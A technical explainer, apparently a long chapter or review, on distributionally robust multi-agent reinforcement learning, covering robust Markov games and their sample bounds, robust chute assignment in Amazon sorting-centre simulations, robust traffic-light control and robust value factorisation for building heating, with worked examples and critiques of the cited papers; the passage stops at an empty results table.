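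Errors in real models are usually linked. Suppose a drone flies out and back and earns 10 for each leg it completes. In still air, it completes each leg with probability 0.8. A steady wind raises this to 0.9 on one leg and lowers it to 0.7 on the other, so the expected total is 16 in either wind direction. A rectangular adversary can put a headwind on both legs, which lowers the expected total to 14. With several drones, the adversary can also make the wind depend on which of them are flying. Wang proves that the robust values would be the same even if the adversary saw the whole history and all agents' current actions before choosing.

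The drone may therefore reject a job that it could complete in any real wind, because the worst case it plans for need not have a single physical cause.

### Robust equilibria and conflicting worst cases

A robust Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium defined with robust values instead of expected returns. A robust coarse correlated equilibrium is defined the same way, so no agent can raise its robust value by ignoring the shared signal and committing to a different policy.

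In the example with failing equipment and ρ = 0.1, joining together is worth 4 to each agent, joining alone is worth −20, and playing safe is worth 2.5. "Both join" and "both play safe" are still Nash equilibria, so agents protected against a faulty model of the equipment still do not know which equilibrium their partner expects.

Each agent also has its own worst case, and these can contradict each other. Suppose two players bet 10 on whether it will rain, and the forecast is 50%. With ρ = 0.1, the player who bet on rain plans for a 40% chance, and the other plans for 60%. Each expects to lose 2, although no single probability of rain would make both lose on average. Both would therefore pay to cancel a bet that is fair according to the forecast.

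The bet is also no longer zero-sum. The two robust values add up to −4 when the forecast is 50%, but to −2 when rain is certain (8 for the winner and −10 for the loser). Shi and colleagues note that the robust version of a two-player zero-sum game is generally not zero-sum, because the players may choose different worst models. The linear programme that minimax-Q solves is then not enough. This problem does not arise for a team with a shared reward and a common radius, because the same model is worst for everyone.

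### DR-NVI: estimate the model, then solve backwards

Shi and colleagues propose an algorithm called distributionally robust Nash value iteration, or DR-NVI. It assumes a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any joint action, which theorists call a generative model. The algorithm has four stages:

1. Query the simulator N times for every step, state and joint action, and use the observed frequencies as the nominal model.
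2. Starting at the last step, calculate each agent's robust payoff for every state and joint action. This is the reward plus the robust backup of the next step's values.
3. Treat these payoffs as a one-shot game in each state, and solve it for the chosen type of equilibrium.
4. Use each agent's expected payoff in that equilibrium as its value for the state, then move back one step and repeat from stage 2.

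Searching over every distribution in the ball would be slow when there are many states. An equivalent formula has only one unknown, a cap w on the next state's value:

max over w of { E[min(V, w)] − ρ(w − min V) }.

Here min V is the value of the worst state. In the equipment example, the best cap is 10, which gives 7 − 0.1 × 30 = 4, as before. The formula resembles the threshold formula for CVaR because the robust backup is 1 − ρ times the CVaR of the worst fraction 1 − ρ, plus ρ times min V.

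In stage 3, a linear programme finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, while Nash equilibria remain intractable in general. The theorems count only simulator queries and leave out this computation. They show that DR-NVI finds an equilibrium to within an error ε, with high probability, after about

S H³ (A₁ × A₂ × … × A_n) D / ε² samples, where D = min{H, 1/ρ_min}.

S is the number of states, H the number of steps, A_i the number of actions available to agent i, and ρ_min the smallest radius of any agent. Rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, for some games, no algorithm can reliably succeed with fewer than about S H³ max(A_i) D / ε² samples. The two bounds differ only in how they depend on the number of actions.

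### Why a larger radius can need less data

D falls as the smallest radius grows, so more robustness can require fewer samples. For ordinary Markov games with the same kind of sampling, the best comparable bound has H⁴ in place of H³D. In a game with 100 steps, a radius of 0.01 or less doesn't lower the bound, while a radius of 0.1 lowers it tenfold. Every agent needs a large radius to get this reduction, because one agent with a radius of 0.01 brings D back to 100. The lower bound contains the same factor, so the reduction is not just a product of the proof technique. The reduction depends on the distance measure, however. Wang cites single-agent results in which uncertainty sets based on chi-squared divergence make learning considerably harder.

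This is probably because the adversary makes the distant future matter less. Whatever the agents do, it can send them to the worst state with probability ρ, so at most a fraction 1 − ρ of any difference in value between next states affects the value of the current step. At ρ = 0.1, a difference of 1 counts for at most 0.35 ten steps earlier and 0.005 fifty steps earlier. Wang uses this to show that the robust values of any two states differ by at most 1/ρ. The agents need less data partly because they plan for a world where their actions have less lasting influence. This is a drawback in tasks that depend on distant consequences, and the sample bound doesn't measure it.

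The saving also depends on keeping ε fixed. In the 100-step game, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 without protection, but by at most 10 at ρ = 0.1. If the designer wants the error to be the same fraction of that range, ε must be ten times smaller, which multiplies the number of samples by 100. Protection then requires ten times as many samples as no protection, instead of a tenth as many.

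### The curse of multiagency

DR-NVI has to query every joint action, so the amount of data it needs grows with the product of the agents' action counts. For ten agents with ten actions each, this product is ten billion, while the lower bound contains only the largest single count, ten. This exponential growth with the number of agents is called the curse of multiagency.

In ordinary Markov games, the algorithm by Jin and colleagues avoids the curse of multiagency when it learns coarse correlated equilibria. This works because an agent can try one of its own actions while the others play as usual, and a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the average result. Robust backups take a worst case, so their result can depend on whether an agent averages over the others' actions before or after taking it.

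Suppose the joint plan always succeeds if both agents join, and the partner joins with probability 0.9. The table gives the plan's value at a radius of 0.1. It includes a second kind of adversary, called contamination, which replaces the nominal distribution with one of its choice 10% of the time.

| Adversary | Worst case for each partner action, then average | Average over the partner's actions, then worst case |
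|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−20) = 4.3 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Contamination | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−20) = 4.3 | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−20) = 4.3 |

In the standard model, the total-variation adversary has a separate allowance for each joint action. The allowance has no effect when the partner stays away, because the outcome is already the worst possible. If the agent first averages the transitions over the partner's actions, the adversary can use its full allowance to lower the probability of success. An algorithm that estimates only the average transition therefore computes a value of 4, when the correct value in the standard game is 4.3.

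### Changing the uncertainty set

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses contamination sets around each joint action. With contamination level R, the robust backup is (1 − R) times the nominal average plus R times the value of the worst state. The order of averaging doesn't matter, so one sample at a time is enough. The paper's upper bound grows with the sum of the action counts, which is 100 for the ten agents, and matches its lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of agents is fixed.

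Contamination also keeps a two-player zero-sum game strictly competitive. In the rain example, the two robust values add up to −2 whatever the forecast. Jiao and Li's algorithm can therefore find a robust Nash equilibrium in such games with the same number of samples.

But contamination gives rather weak protection. As Farhat and colleagues note, a problem with contamination is equivalent to an ordinary one with a particular discount factor. Contamination shrinks all differences in future value by the same proportion, for risky and safe actions alike. In the equipment example, the plan's value falls from 7 to 4.3 and the safe action's from 5 to 2.5, and the plan stays ahead at every contamination level below 1. Contamination can change an agent's choice only if the agent has to weigh immediate rewards against later ones.

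Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead make 4 the correct answer by definition. For each of an agent's own actions, they average the nominal transitions over what the other agents would do and put a total-variation ball around the result. They call this a fictitious uncertainty set, and it changes whenever the other agents change their policies.

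Shi and colleagues justify fictitious sets by citing experiments in behavioural economics in which people seem to average over what others might do and then apply caution to the result. This is a reason to use the sets to model human players, but it is less clear why a robot's designer should adopt them. The sets also combine doubt about the environment with doubt about the other agents' behaviour, since each agent faces a single adversary that can alter both.

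Their algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, works backwards like DR-NVI but has the agents learn by repeated play at each step. In every round, it samples each agent's actions while the other agents follow their current policies, then shifts each agent's policy towards actions with higher robust payoffs. The bound again depends on the sum of the action counts but grows with H⁶ and 1/ε⁴.

These algorithms output a probability distribution over sets of independent policies, so the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium has to average robust values over that distribution. The formula printed in the 2024 paper computes the best deviation separately for each set of policies drawn, which, taken literally, would require every set to be a robust Nash equilibrium. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* instead uses a single best deviation against the whole distribution, as the equilibrium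 concept requires.

That 2026 paper extends fictitious sets to very large or infinite state spaces. It assumes that average transitions and rewards are linear in d known features of the state and an agent's own action. The algorithm then needs to sample at most d(d + 1)/2 state-action pairs per agent, or 210 for 20 features, and uses regression to estimate the rest. It needs about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples in total, regardless of the number of states. In a small game without useful features, d is the number of states times the largest number of actions any agent has, and the bound grows with the cube of that product.

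### Keeping the standard set

Wang showed in November 2026 that an algorithm can avoid the curse with ordinary total-variation sets around every joint action. As in Robust-Q-FTRL, the agents repeatedly play a one-shot game at each state, working backward from the last step. In each round, they draw a joint action from their current policies, and the algorithm queries the simulator a fixed number of times for that joint action only. Each agent uses these shared samples to calculate its robust payoff, with its own radius and future values, and then adjusts the weight of the action it played. The algorithm outputs a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

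The algorithm needs a batch because no calculation from a single observed transition can give an unbiased robust backup for every possible transition distribution. With n samples, the average error is at most the range of future values divided by 2√n. For a range of 10 and a batch of 2,500, the bound is 0.1. The bound does not depend on the number of states, so the algorithm does not have to estimate a whole transition distribution accurately.

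| Algorithm | Uncertainty set | Samples, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | total variation, each joint action | S H³ D × product of action counts / ε² |
| Jiao and Li's | contamination, each joint action | S H³ D × sum of action counts / ε² |
| Robust-Q-FTRL | total variation, fictitious | S H⁶ D × sum of action counts / ε⁴ |
| Linear version | total variation, fictitious | H⁹ d³ / ε⁴ |
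| Wang's | total variation, each joint action | S H⁵ D⁴ × largest action count / ε⁴ |

For contamination sets, D uses R instead of the smallest radius. DR-NVI can find Nash equilibria, while the other algorithms find coarse correlated equilibria, except Jiao and Li's in two-player zero-sum games.

Wang's method has a lower sample bound than DR-NVI only when there are enough agents. With ten steps, a radius of 0.1, an error of 1 and ten actions per agent, the two bounds are equal for six agents, and Wang's is lower from seven onwards. At six agents, each bound is already ten billion samples per state before constants, and the constant in Wang's theorem is 8,224.

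In this analysis, if every radius is zero, one sample per round is enough, and the bound on the data needed grows only with H⁵/ε². Any positive radius requires a batch, which raises the bound to H⁹/ε⁴ when the radius is very small. Larger radii lower the bound again.

### Learning without a simulator

Farhat and colleagues study agents that can learn only by playing episodes in the nominal environment. They measure progress by regret, the total over all episodes of how far the agents' policies were from a robust equilibrium. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the average policy approaches an equilibrium.

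With total-variation sets, this can be impossible. The adversary may send the agents to a state that never occurs in the nominal environment, so they cannot learn what to do there however long they play. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which the regret of every algorithm grows in proportion to K. To rule out such cases, they assume that each agent has "failure states" in which it receives no reward and from which it can never escape. Since rewards are never negative, no state is worse for an agent than its failure states, and the agent knows their value is zero without visiting them.

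Under this assumption, the MORNAVI algorithm's regret grows with the square root of K. The algorithm first uses the model estimated so far to calculate robust payoffs, which are pessimistic about the environment. It then adds an optimistic bonus for joint actions with little data, so the agents explore them.

Uncertainty sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence don't need the assumption, because their adversary cannot make an impossible transition possible. But the sample bound then includes a factor of exp(2H²), which exceeds 10⁸⁶ for a ten-step game. Farhat and colleagues say that the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability can replace this factor, but the replacement helps only if no transition is extremely rare.

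MORNAVI's bounds still grow with the number of joint actions. Farhat and colleagues argued that this growth may be inevitable, because agents need to know the whole model to find the worst case. Wang later showed that it can be avoided with a simulator if the goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Farhat and colleagues' lower bound is for Nash equilibria, which can take exponentially many samples to learn even in ordinary games. Wang leaves the online case open.

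*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* avoids the curse of multiagency in online learning, but only with fictitious sets and a different way of collecting data, in which the agents can also play in approximately worst-case environments from the uncertainty set. Robotics and self-driving projects already train in deliberately difficult conditions, so the idea is realistic for simulators. But it requires an environment that engineers can change on demand, which agents learning on a real road would not have.

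In 2026, Roch and Wang studied another variant, which evaluates policies by their long-run average reward per step instead of their total reward over a fixed number of steps.

The evidence for robust Markov games is still mostly theoretical. The two papers led by Shi and those on contamination sets, linear features and shared batches prove how much data an algorithm needs to find a robust equilibrium. They report no experiments with trained agents, so they don't test whether that equilibrium works better than an ordinary one when the real environment differs from the simulator. They also take the radius as given, although the drone and equipment examples show that the shape of the set can matter as much as its size. Designers with records of past conditions can instead build the set from those records, as researchers did for Amazon's sorting warehouses.

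## Amazon's sorting warehouses: robustness to changing package flows

In an Amazon robotic sorting centre, packages arrive at stations around the edge of the floor, and mobile robots carry them to chutes in the middle. Each chute serves one destination at a time, and a busy destination may need several. If a destination has too few, robots take its excess packages to a recirculation chute, which sends them through the system again. The right assignment of chutes depends on which packages arrive and when, which changes with the season. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, trained a policy to cope with these changes, using records of past arrivals as the uncertainty set.

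### One agent per destination

Each destination is an agent. It observes how many of its packages have recirculated so far, how many chutes it has and how many are free, then requests between 0 and 10 new ones. Its reward at each step is

rᵢ = −(packages for i in recirculation) − 2 × (new chutes for i).

A new chute is therefore worth taking only if it is expected to save more than two units of recirculation penalty over time.

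The team's action value is a sum of per-agent values, as in VDN. With unlimited chutes, each agent could simply pick its own best action. Here the agents share M free chutes, so a solver chooses all the requests together by integer programming:

maximise Q₁(a₁) + … + Q_N(a_N) subject to a₁ + … + a_N ≤ M,

where each aᵢ is a whole number. Suppose two chutes are free. Destination A values zero, one or two new chutes at −60, −20 and −10, and destination B values them at −40, −15 and −12. Each would take both chutes if it could. Giving both to A yields a total of −50 and giving both to B yields −72, but one each yields −35, so the solver splits them. The agents no longer act separately after training, since the solver needs everyone's values.

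Shen, McClosky and colleagues introduced this design in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in Large-Scale Robotic Warehouse Sortation Centers* (2023). In their simulation, the learned policy left fewer packages unsorted than either a fixed assignment or a rule that favoured destinations with the most packages waiting or arriving. Because the solver enforces the budget, a policy trained with 100 assignable chutes also worked with 80 or 120 without retraining. But the policy relied on package arrivals following the same distribution in use as in training.

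### Past seasons as an uncertainty set

Liu and colleagues clustered four years of arrival data by week number into 21 groups. For each group, they estimated the probability that a package is for a given destination and arrives at a given time of day. The uncertainty set contains these 21 distributions and all their mixtures, so defining it requires no nominal model or radius.

Optimising for the worst member of such a set is called group distributionally robust optimisation. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to supervised learning, where a model can have a low average error and still do badly on a small group. As Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, write it, the objective is

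min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_g is the expected loss on group g, and the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to one.

Suppose a warehouse has four chutes that can each handle 50 packages a day, and two destinations, north and south. On a spring day, 160 packages go north and 40 go south. On an autumn day, the numbers are reversed. The table shows how many packages recirculate.

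| Chutes (north–south) | Spring | Autumn | Average if 80% of days are spring days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 10 | 110 | 30 |
| 2–2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Ordinary training on mostly spring data favours the 3–1 split, while the robust objective favours 2–2. The 2–2 split lowers the worst case from 110 to 60 but doubles the average from 30 to 60. A policy that can move chutes during the day may avoid much of this increase by reacting as recirculation builds up.

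Mixtures of seasons need no separate check. If a fraction q of days are spring days, the 3–1 split recirculates 10q + 110(1 − q) packages on average, which is never more than 110. In general, the expected reward under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' expected rewards, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. For any state and joint action, checking the 21 groups is therefore enough to find the worst case among all their mixtures.

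This argument covers a mixture of spring and autumn days, but not a single day that blends the two patterns. In the example, a blended day is no worse than the mixture. If 100 packages go each way, the 3–1 split recirculates 50, compared with an average of 60 over equal numbers of spring and autumn days. This is because overflow above a fixed capacity is a convex function of arrivals, and other tasks may not have this convexity.

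The set also leaves out changes in total volume, because Liu and colleagues assume that the same number of packages arrives every day. Their policy accounts for packages going to different places at different times, but not for a holiday peak that brings more packages.

### Why not minimise the worst prediction error?

Q-learning trains a network by reducing its prediction error. Liu and colleagues point out that using this error as the loss L_g doesn't generally produce the policy with the best worst-case reward.

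In the example, the 3–1 split earns −10 in spring and −110 in autumn, ignoring the charge for chutes, which is the same for both splits. A single prediction for both seasons has the smallest worst-case error at −60, halfway between the two values. The 2–2 split earns −60 in both seasons, so its prediction is also −60. The two splits therefore look equally good by their predictions, although the 3–1 split earns 50 less in autumn.

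Liu and colleagues instead put the worst case into the training target:

y = min over g of E_g[r(s, a)] + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The network then learns −110 for 3–1 and −60 for 2–2. If arrivals affect only the rewards, repeated updates like these converge to a single robust value function. In the large warehouse, arrivals also affect the next state. In theory, the reward and the future then have separate worst cases, but the algorithm uses a single group for both. Liu and colleagues measured the resulting error in the worst-case return at less than 0.57%. A single group is arguably the better definition, since the same packages determine both the reward and the next state.

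The adversary can still choose a different group at each step, such as spring arrivals in the morning and autumn arrivals in the afternoon. Such a day may match nothing in the records, like the headwind on both legs of the drone's trip. In *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) build a similar set from several hospitals' records to learn one treatment policy for all of them. They note that the set includes combinations that match no single hospital, and treat this as protection against a broader class of environments. Including these combinations can also make a policy cautious about situations that never arise.

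### Predicting the worst group

An exact target requires simulating each decision under all 21 groups. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues train a contextual bandit, a learner that sees a context, picks one of several options and observes the reward for that option only. Here the context is the state and the agents' joint action, the options are the groups, and the bandit looks for the lowest reward. Training has three stages:

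1. Train an ordinary policy.
2. Run that policy in the simulator. At each step, the bandit usually picks the group it expects to be worst and sometimes a random one. It then observes the reward and improves its prediction.
3. Freeze the bandit and train the robust policy, simulating each decision only under the group that the bandit predicts to be worst.

In the small simulation described below, robust training took less than 300 seconds with the bandit and at least 2,900 seconds with an exhaustive search. In the large simulation, the exhaustive search took about 924 hours on a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors. Training with the bandit converged much faster because each step needed one simulation instead of 21.

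In the large simulation, the bandit's prediction errors were below 1% of the recirculation rate, although they were larger in the first hour of each simulated day. But the bandit learns from the states that the ordinary policy visits, and the robust policy may visit others. It also ranks groups by their immediate reward, so it could miss a group whose harm comes mostly later.

A common alternative is to give more weight to groups with high losses as training proceeds. Liu and colleagues argue that this may work poorly in multi-agent learning because the data change with the policy, but they report no comparison. Panaganti and colleagues used reweighting in reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematics problems, regrouping the problems by difficulty as the model improved. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by a relative 9% to 13%, depending on model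 size. This suggests that reweighting can work while the policy changes, at least with a single learner.

### The small simulation: what seeking the worst case adds

The small warehouse has 10 chutes, 20 destinations and 9 groups of arrivals. Each run lasts five simulated hours and brings in 12,000 packages. The table gives averages over the nine groups.

| Training | Recirculation rate | Packages recirculated |
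|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% ± 2.35 | 259 |
| Robust method, random group at each step | 1.56% ± 1.45 | 187 |
| Robust method, predicted worst group | 0.56% ± 0.18 | 68 |
| Robust method, exhaustive search | 0.55% ± 0.13 | 66 |
| Separate policy for each group | 0.53% ± 0.14 | 63 |

The ordinary policy trained on the same nine groups, so a lack of varied data doesn't explain its worse result. Choosing the group at random lowered the rate by 0.6 percentage points, and choosing the predicted worst group lowered it by another 1.0. The second reduction is the study's best evidence that seeking the worst case is useful in itself. The smaller spread also suggests that the robust policy avoided the ordinary policy's worst results, though the table doesn't give the rate for the worst group.

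Robustness seems to add very few unsorted packages here, with 0.56% unsorted against 0.53% for policies that specialise in one group. This is partly because, in this simulation, a destination with a chute never overflows, so packages recirculate only if their destination has no chute. In every group, nearly all packages are for the first ten destinations, and there are ten chutes. Under the published arrival formula, giving each of those destinations one chute would leave at most about 0.14% of packages unsorted in any group. One assignment therefore suits all nine groups, and the agents don't face the trade-off between spring and autumn. The specialised policies, which Liu and colleagues call the theoretical optimum, were probably not optimal, because their rate is well above 0.14%.

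### The large simulation: 80% less recirculation than what?

The large simulation has 187 chutes, 120 destinations and the 21 groups from the historical data. Each run covers 11 hours in five-minute steps. Compared with ordinary training, the robust policy cut the recirculation rate by an average of 80%, while separate policies for each group cut it by 85%. Liu and colleagues call this difference marginal, but the robust policy left about 20% of the baseline's recirculation and the specialised policies about 15%, so recirculation was roughly a third higher with the robust policy than with policies that relied on knowing the group in advance.

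The ordinary policy was trained only on Year 4 data, while the robust policy was trained on all four years. Averaging the published group results by year shows how much this difference in training data matters.

| Test arrivals | Groups | Cut in recirculation rate | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5 | 94% | +27% |
| Year 2 | 6 | 87% | +5% |
| Year 3 | 5 | 84% | +7% |
| Year 4 | 5 | 62% | +3% |

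Some of the robust policy's advantage in Years 1 to 3 must come from the use of those years' data in training. Year 4 is a fairer comparison, and the robust policy still cut recirculation by 62% that year. But in two of the Year 4 groups, it sorted 1% and 6% fewer packages than the ordinary policy. The reward penalises recirculation and new chutes but doesn't count sorted packages directly.

The study's summary figures are also hard to reconcile with its results by group. In the summary, throughput rises by 5.6% and the number of recirculated packages falls by 34%, but the averages across the 21 groups are about 10% and 82%. For confidentiality, Liu and colleagues published only relative improvements for this simulation, so the original recirculation rate is unknown. An 80% cut would matter much more if 20% of packages had been recirculating than if 1% had.

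The test arrivals were new samples, but they came from the same 21 distributions the robust policy had trained on. Liu and colleagues also tested arrivals outside the set of mixtures and report that the policy still performed well. Training on three years and testing on the fourth would have been closer to the problem a warehouse faces.

### Deployment and follow-up

All these results are from simulations, and there appears to be no public statement that Amazon uses the policy in its warehouses. Amazon has announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the movements of its warehouse robots, but DeepFleet doesn't assign chutes.

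Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) applied the method to traffic lights in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*. They simulated nine junctions, with distances taken from central Athens, under eight patterns of demand, one based on recorded traffic and seven invented. Every ten minutes, a worst-case estimator uses the speed and density of traffic at each junction to select the blend of patterns predicted to cause the most waiting. The blend combines the flows of cars themselves, so the worst case need not be any one of the eight patterns.

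The robust controller's longest average queue for any pattern was 51 cars, compared with 105 for the ordinary controller, and its lowest average speed was 38% higher. Its queues were also 42% shorter on a ninth pattern, based on Sioux Falls, that neither controller had trained on.

As in the large warehouse, the baseline had less varied training. It was trained on only one evenly spread pattern, in 15-minute episodes, while the robust controller started from the trained baseline and was then trained further in 160-minute episodes. The tests lasted an hour. The robust controller did better on every pattern, including a nearly uniform one that resembled the baseline's training data, where robustness would normally reduce performance. The extra training and longer episodes may therefore explain much of the gain, and Pei and colleagues did not test a controller trained on random blends. They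 acknowledge that their frozen estimator identifies the baseline's weaknesses, which may differ from those of the improved controller.

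## Robust value factorisation: one shared worst case for the whole team

The warehouse policy learned from records of many past seasons, and a central solver chose all the agents' actions together. Many teams instead train in a single simulator, and each agent then has to act alone on what it can observe. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, try to protect such a team against errors in its simulator.

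Value factorisation gives each agent its own value for each of its actions, so the agents can act separately. If these values are made cautious using the single-agent definition, where each agent scores an action by its value in whichever environment is worst for that agent, two agents may prepare for different environments. Their cautious choices may then not form the team's best cautious joint action.

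### Two agents, two worst cases

In Qu and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the environment is either A or B. The agents' values add up to the team's value, as in VDN.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
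| Team, both take action 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Team, agent 1 takes 1 and agent 2 takes 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Team, agent 1 takes 2 and agent 2 takes 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Team, both take action 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If each agent chooses its action using the last column, agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1. This guarantees the team 0.6, but the agents could have guaranteed 0.7 by taking the same action. This happens because each agent evaluates its two actions under different environments. Agent 1, for example, assumes environment A when it considers action 1 and environment B when it considers action 2.

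The individual values are also partly arbitrary, since only their sum has to match the team's value. Suppose we add 0.5 to both of agent 1's values in environment A and subtract 0.5 from both of agent 2's. The team's values stay the same, but action 1 now has the better worst-case value for each agent on its own, and the team gets its guaranteed 0.7. So whether the naive method works can depend on how training happens to divide the credit.

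### Giving every agent the same environment

Qu and colleagues extend the individual-global-max principle, which RiskQ adapted to risk measures, to robust values. Their version, DrIGM, requires that the agents' individually best actions together form a joint action with the highest robust value for the team. They construct the individual values in three steps:

1. Find the joint action ā with the highest robust team value.
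2. Find the environment P* that is worst for the team when it takes ā.
3. Give every agent its ordinary individual values in P*.

Suppose two fishing boats share their catch, and each can fish near the coast or out at sea. Boat 1's fish do badly in warm years and boat 2's do badly in cold ones.

| | Cold year | Warm year |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1, coast | 5 | 2 |
| Boat 1, open sea | 4 | 3 |
| Boat 2, coast | 1 | 6 |
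| Boat 2, open sea | 0 | 6 |

The boats' total catch is lower in a cold year wherever they go, so a cold year is the team's worst case. If boat 1 plans for its own worst case, a warm year, it heads out to sea, and the total catch in a cold year is 4 + 1 = 5. If both boats use the cold-year values, they stay near the coast and catch 6 in total.

The theorem has a short proof. If the individual values in P* satisfy the ordinary principle, the agents' separate choices maximise the team's value in P*. If P* is also the worst environment for every joint action, as the cold year is, the team's values in P* are its robust values, so the same choices maximise those too. A rectangular uncertainty set always contains an environment that is worst for every joint action, because the adversary picks the transitions separately after each one.

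However, the theorem as printed requires only that P* be worst for ā, which is not enough. In the counterexample, ā can be "both take action 1", which is worth 0.7 in both environments, A and B, so either qualifies as P*. With the values from A, the agents choose actions 2 and 1, which guarantee 0.6. With the values from B, they choose 1 and 2, which guarantee only 0.4. The proof relies on the best joint action in P* also being best in the robust sense, which is not true here. Qu and colleagues present the example as repaired, but they take agent 1's values from B and agent 2's from A, which contradicts their own definition.

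The two-environment set is not rectangular, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Making the set rectangular adds an environment with the worst result for each combination of actions: 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. This environment is the right shared worst case, but in it each agent's better action depends on what the other does, which neither VDN's sum nor QMIX's mixing network can represent.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that every environment in the set has individual values that satisfy the ordinary principle, though Qu and colleagues note that only the worst environment needs them. A second theorem shows that the structures of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are each sufficient. QTRAN learns a separate value for the joint action. The sum of the agents' values, after a correction that depends only on the situation, must equal this joint value at the agents' preferred joint action and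 be at least as high at every other joint action.

Qu and colleagues give an example in which the worst environment is easier to factorise than the training environment. However, the values in this example are easy to split because every joint action in the worst environment is worth 0.4, so the agents' choices make no difference.

### What the lower bound covers

The robust value of a joint action is a minimum over the uncertainty set, so if the real environment lies inside that set, the robust value is never higher than the action's value in the real environment. As stated, however, the theorem compares the robust value with the best that any team could achieve in the real environment, so an operator cannot use it to determine what return the trained team will get.

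Single-agent theory gives a more useful guarantee. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines the optimal robust policy as the one with the highest worst-case value, so it earns at least that much in every environment in the set. A team that reproduces the optimal robust joint policy has the same guarantee. Qu and colleagues assume that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, which makes the team equivalent to a single controller as long as the factorisation is exact, although a trained network only approximates these values.

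A small total-variation set is also unlikely to contain the real environment, because total variation measures how much probability has to move, not how far. Suppose a simulator predicts that a room will be at exactly 20.0 degrees in five minutes, while the real room will be at 20.1. The two distributions share no outcomes, so their distance is 1, the maximum, and no radius below 1 covers the error. The guarantee suits rare failures better than small, constant inaccuracies.

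### The training targets

The agents train much as in ordinary value factorisation, except that the target for the team's value is more pessimistic. For a contamination set, which replaces the nominal next state with the worst one a fraction ρ of the time, the target is

y = r + γ(1 − ρ) Q_team(h′, ā′).

Here h′ denotes the agents' next histories of observations and actions, and ā′ denotes the actions each agent would then choose separately.

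The full formula also includes γρ times the value of the worst state, which is impractical to find when there are very many states. Panaganti and colleagues removed this term by assuming a fail state like those in MORNAVI's analysis, such as a robot that has fallen over and cannot get up. The worst state's value is then zero, as long as rewards are never negative. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) relies only on the weaker assumption that the lowest robust value of any state is zero.

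For a total-variation set, the target is

y = r + γ max over w of { (1 − ρ)w − E[max(w − Q_team(h′, ā′), 0)] }.

This is the capped formula from robust Markov games with the worst state's value set to zero. Qu and colleagues train an additional network to predict the best cap for each state and joint action. Both targets use only data from the training environment. After training, the agents need neither the cap nor the team's value.

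As in robust Markov games, contamination is equivalent to lowering the discount factor, here from γ to γ(1 − ρ). *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding equivalence for a single agent. In the building experiments described below, the discount factor is about 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of a day, or 288 five-minute steps. A radius of ρ = 0.01 would shorten this horizon to about six hours, and a radius of 0.1 to less than 50 minutes. When the next state is certain, the total-variation target reduces to the same formula as the contamination target.

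### Heating a building in another climate

In the main experiment, each agent controls the heating in one zone of a simulated building. It observes the zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from the sun and the occupants. The team's reward penalises energy use and deviations from the target temperatures.

Rewards are therefore never positive, which conflicts with the fail-state assumption, because a state worth zero would be the best one instead of the worst. Suppose the next state is certain to be worth −100, the worst state is worth −200 and ρ is 0.1. The correct contaminated value is −110, but the simplified formula gives −90. The paper describes shifting returns for reporting but not for training. The omitted term, ρ times the worst state's value, is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change which actions look best, but the learned values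 are no longer lower bounds. The same is true of the total-variation target as long as the cap can be negative. The printed formula doesn't allow a negative cap, so it would reduce to the ordinary target when state values are negative, but the network that predicts the cap seems to have no such restriction.

The ordinary and robust teams trained on days 1 to 200 of Tucson's climate data. The seasonal test used days 400 to 600 in Tucson, and the combined test used the same days in New York. Qu and colleagues also tested the group-robust method from Amazon's warehouses, training it on five climates: Tucson, Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso and Seattle. The table gives average scores over five training runs. A score of 1 would mean no penalty, and 0 means a penalty of 9,000.

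| Training | Season: VDN | Season: QMIX | Season: QTRAN | Climate and season: VDN | Climate and season: QMIX | Climate and season: QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
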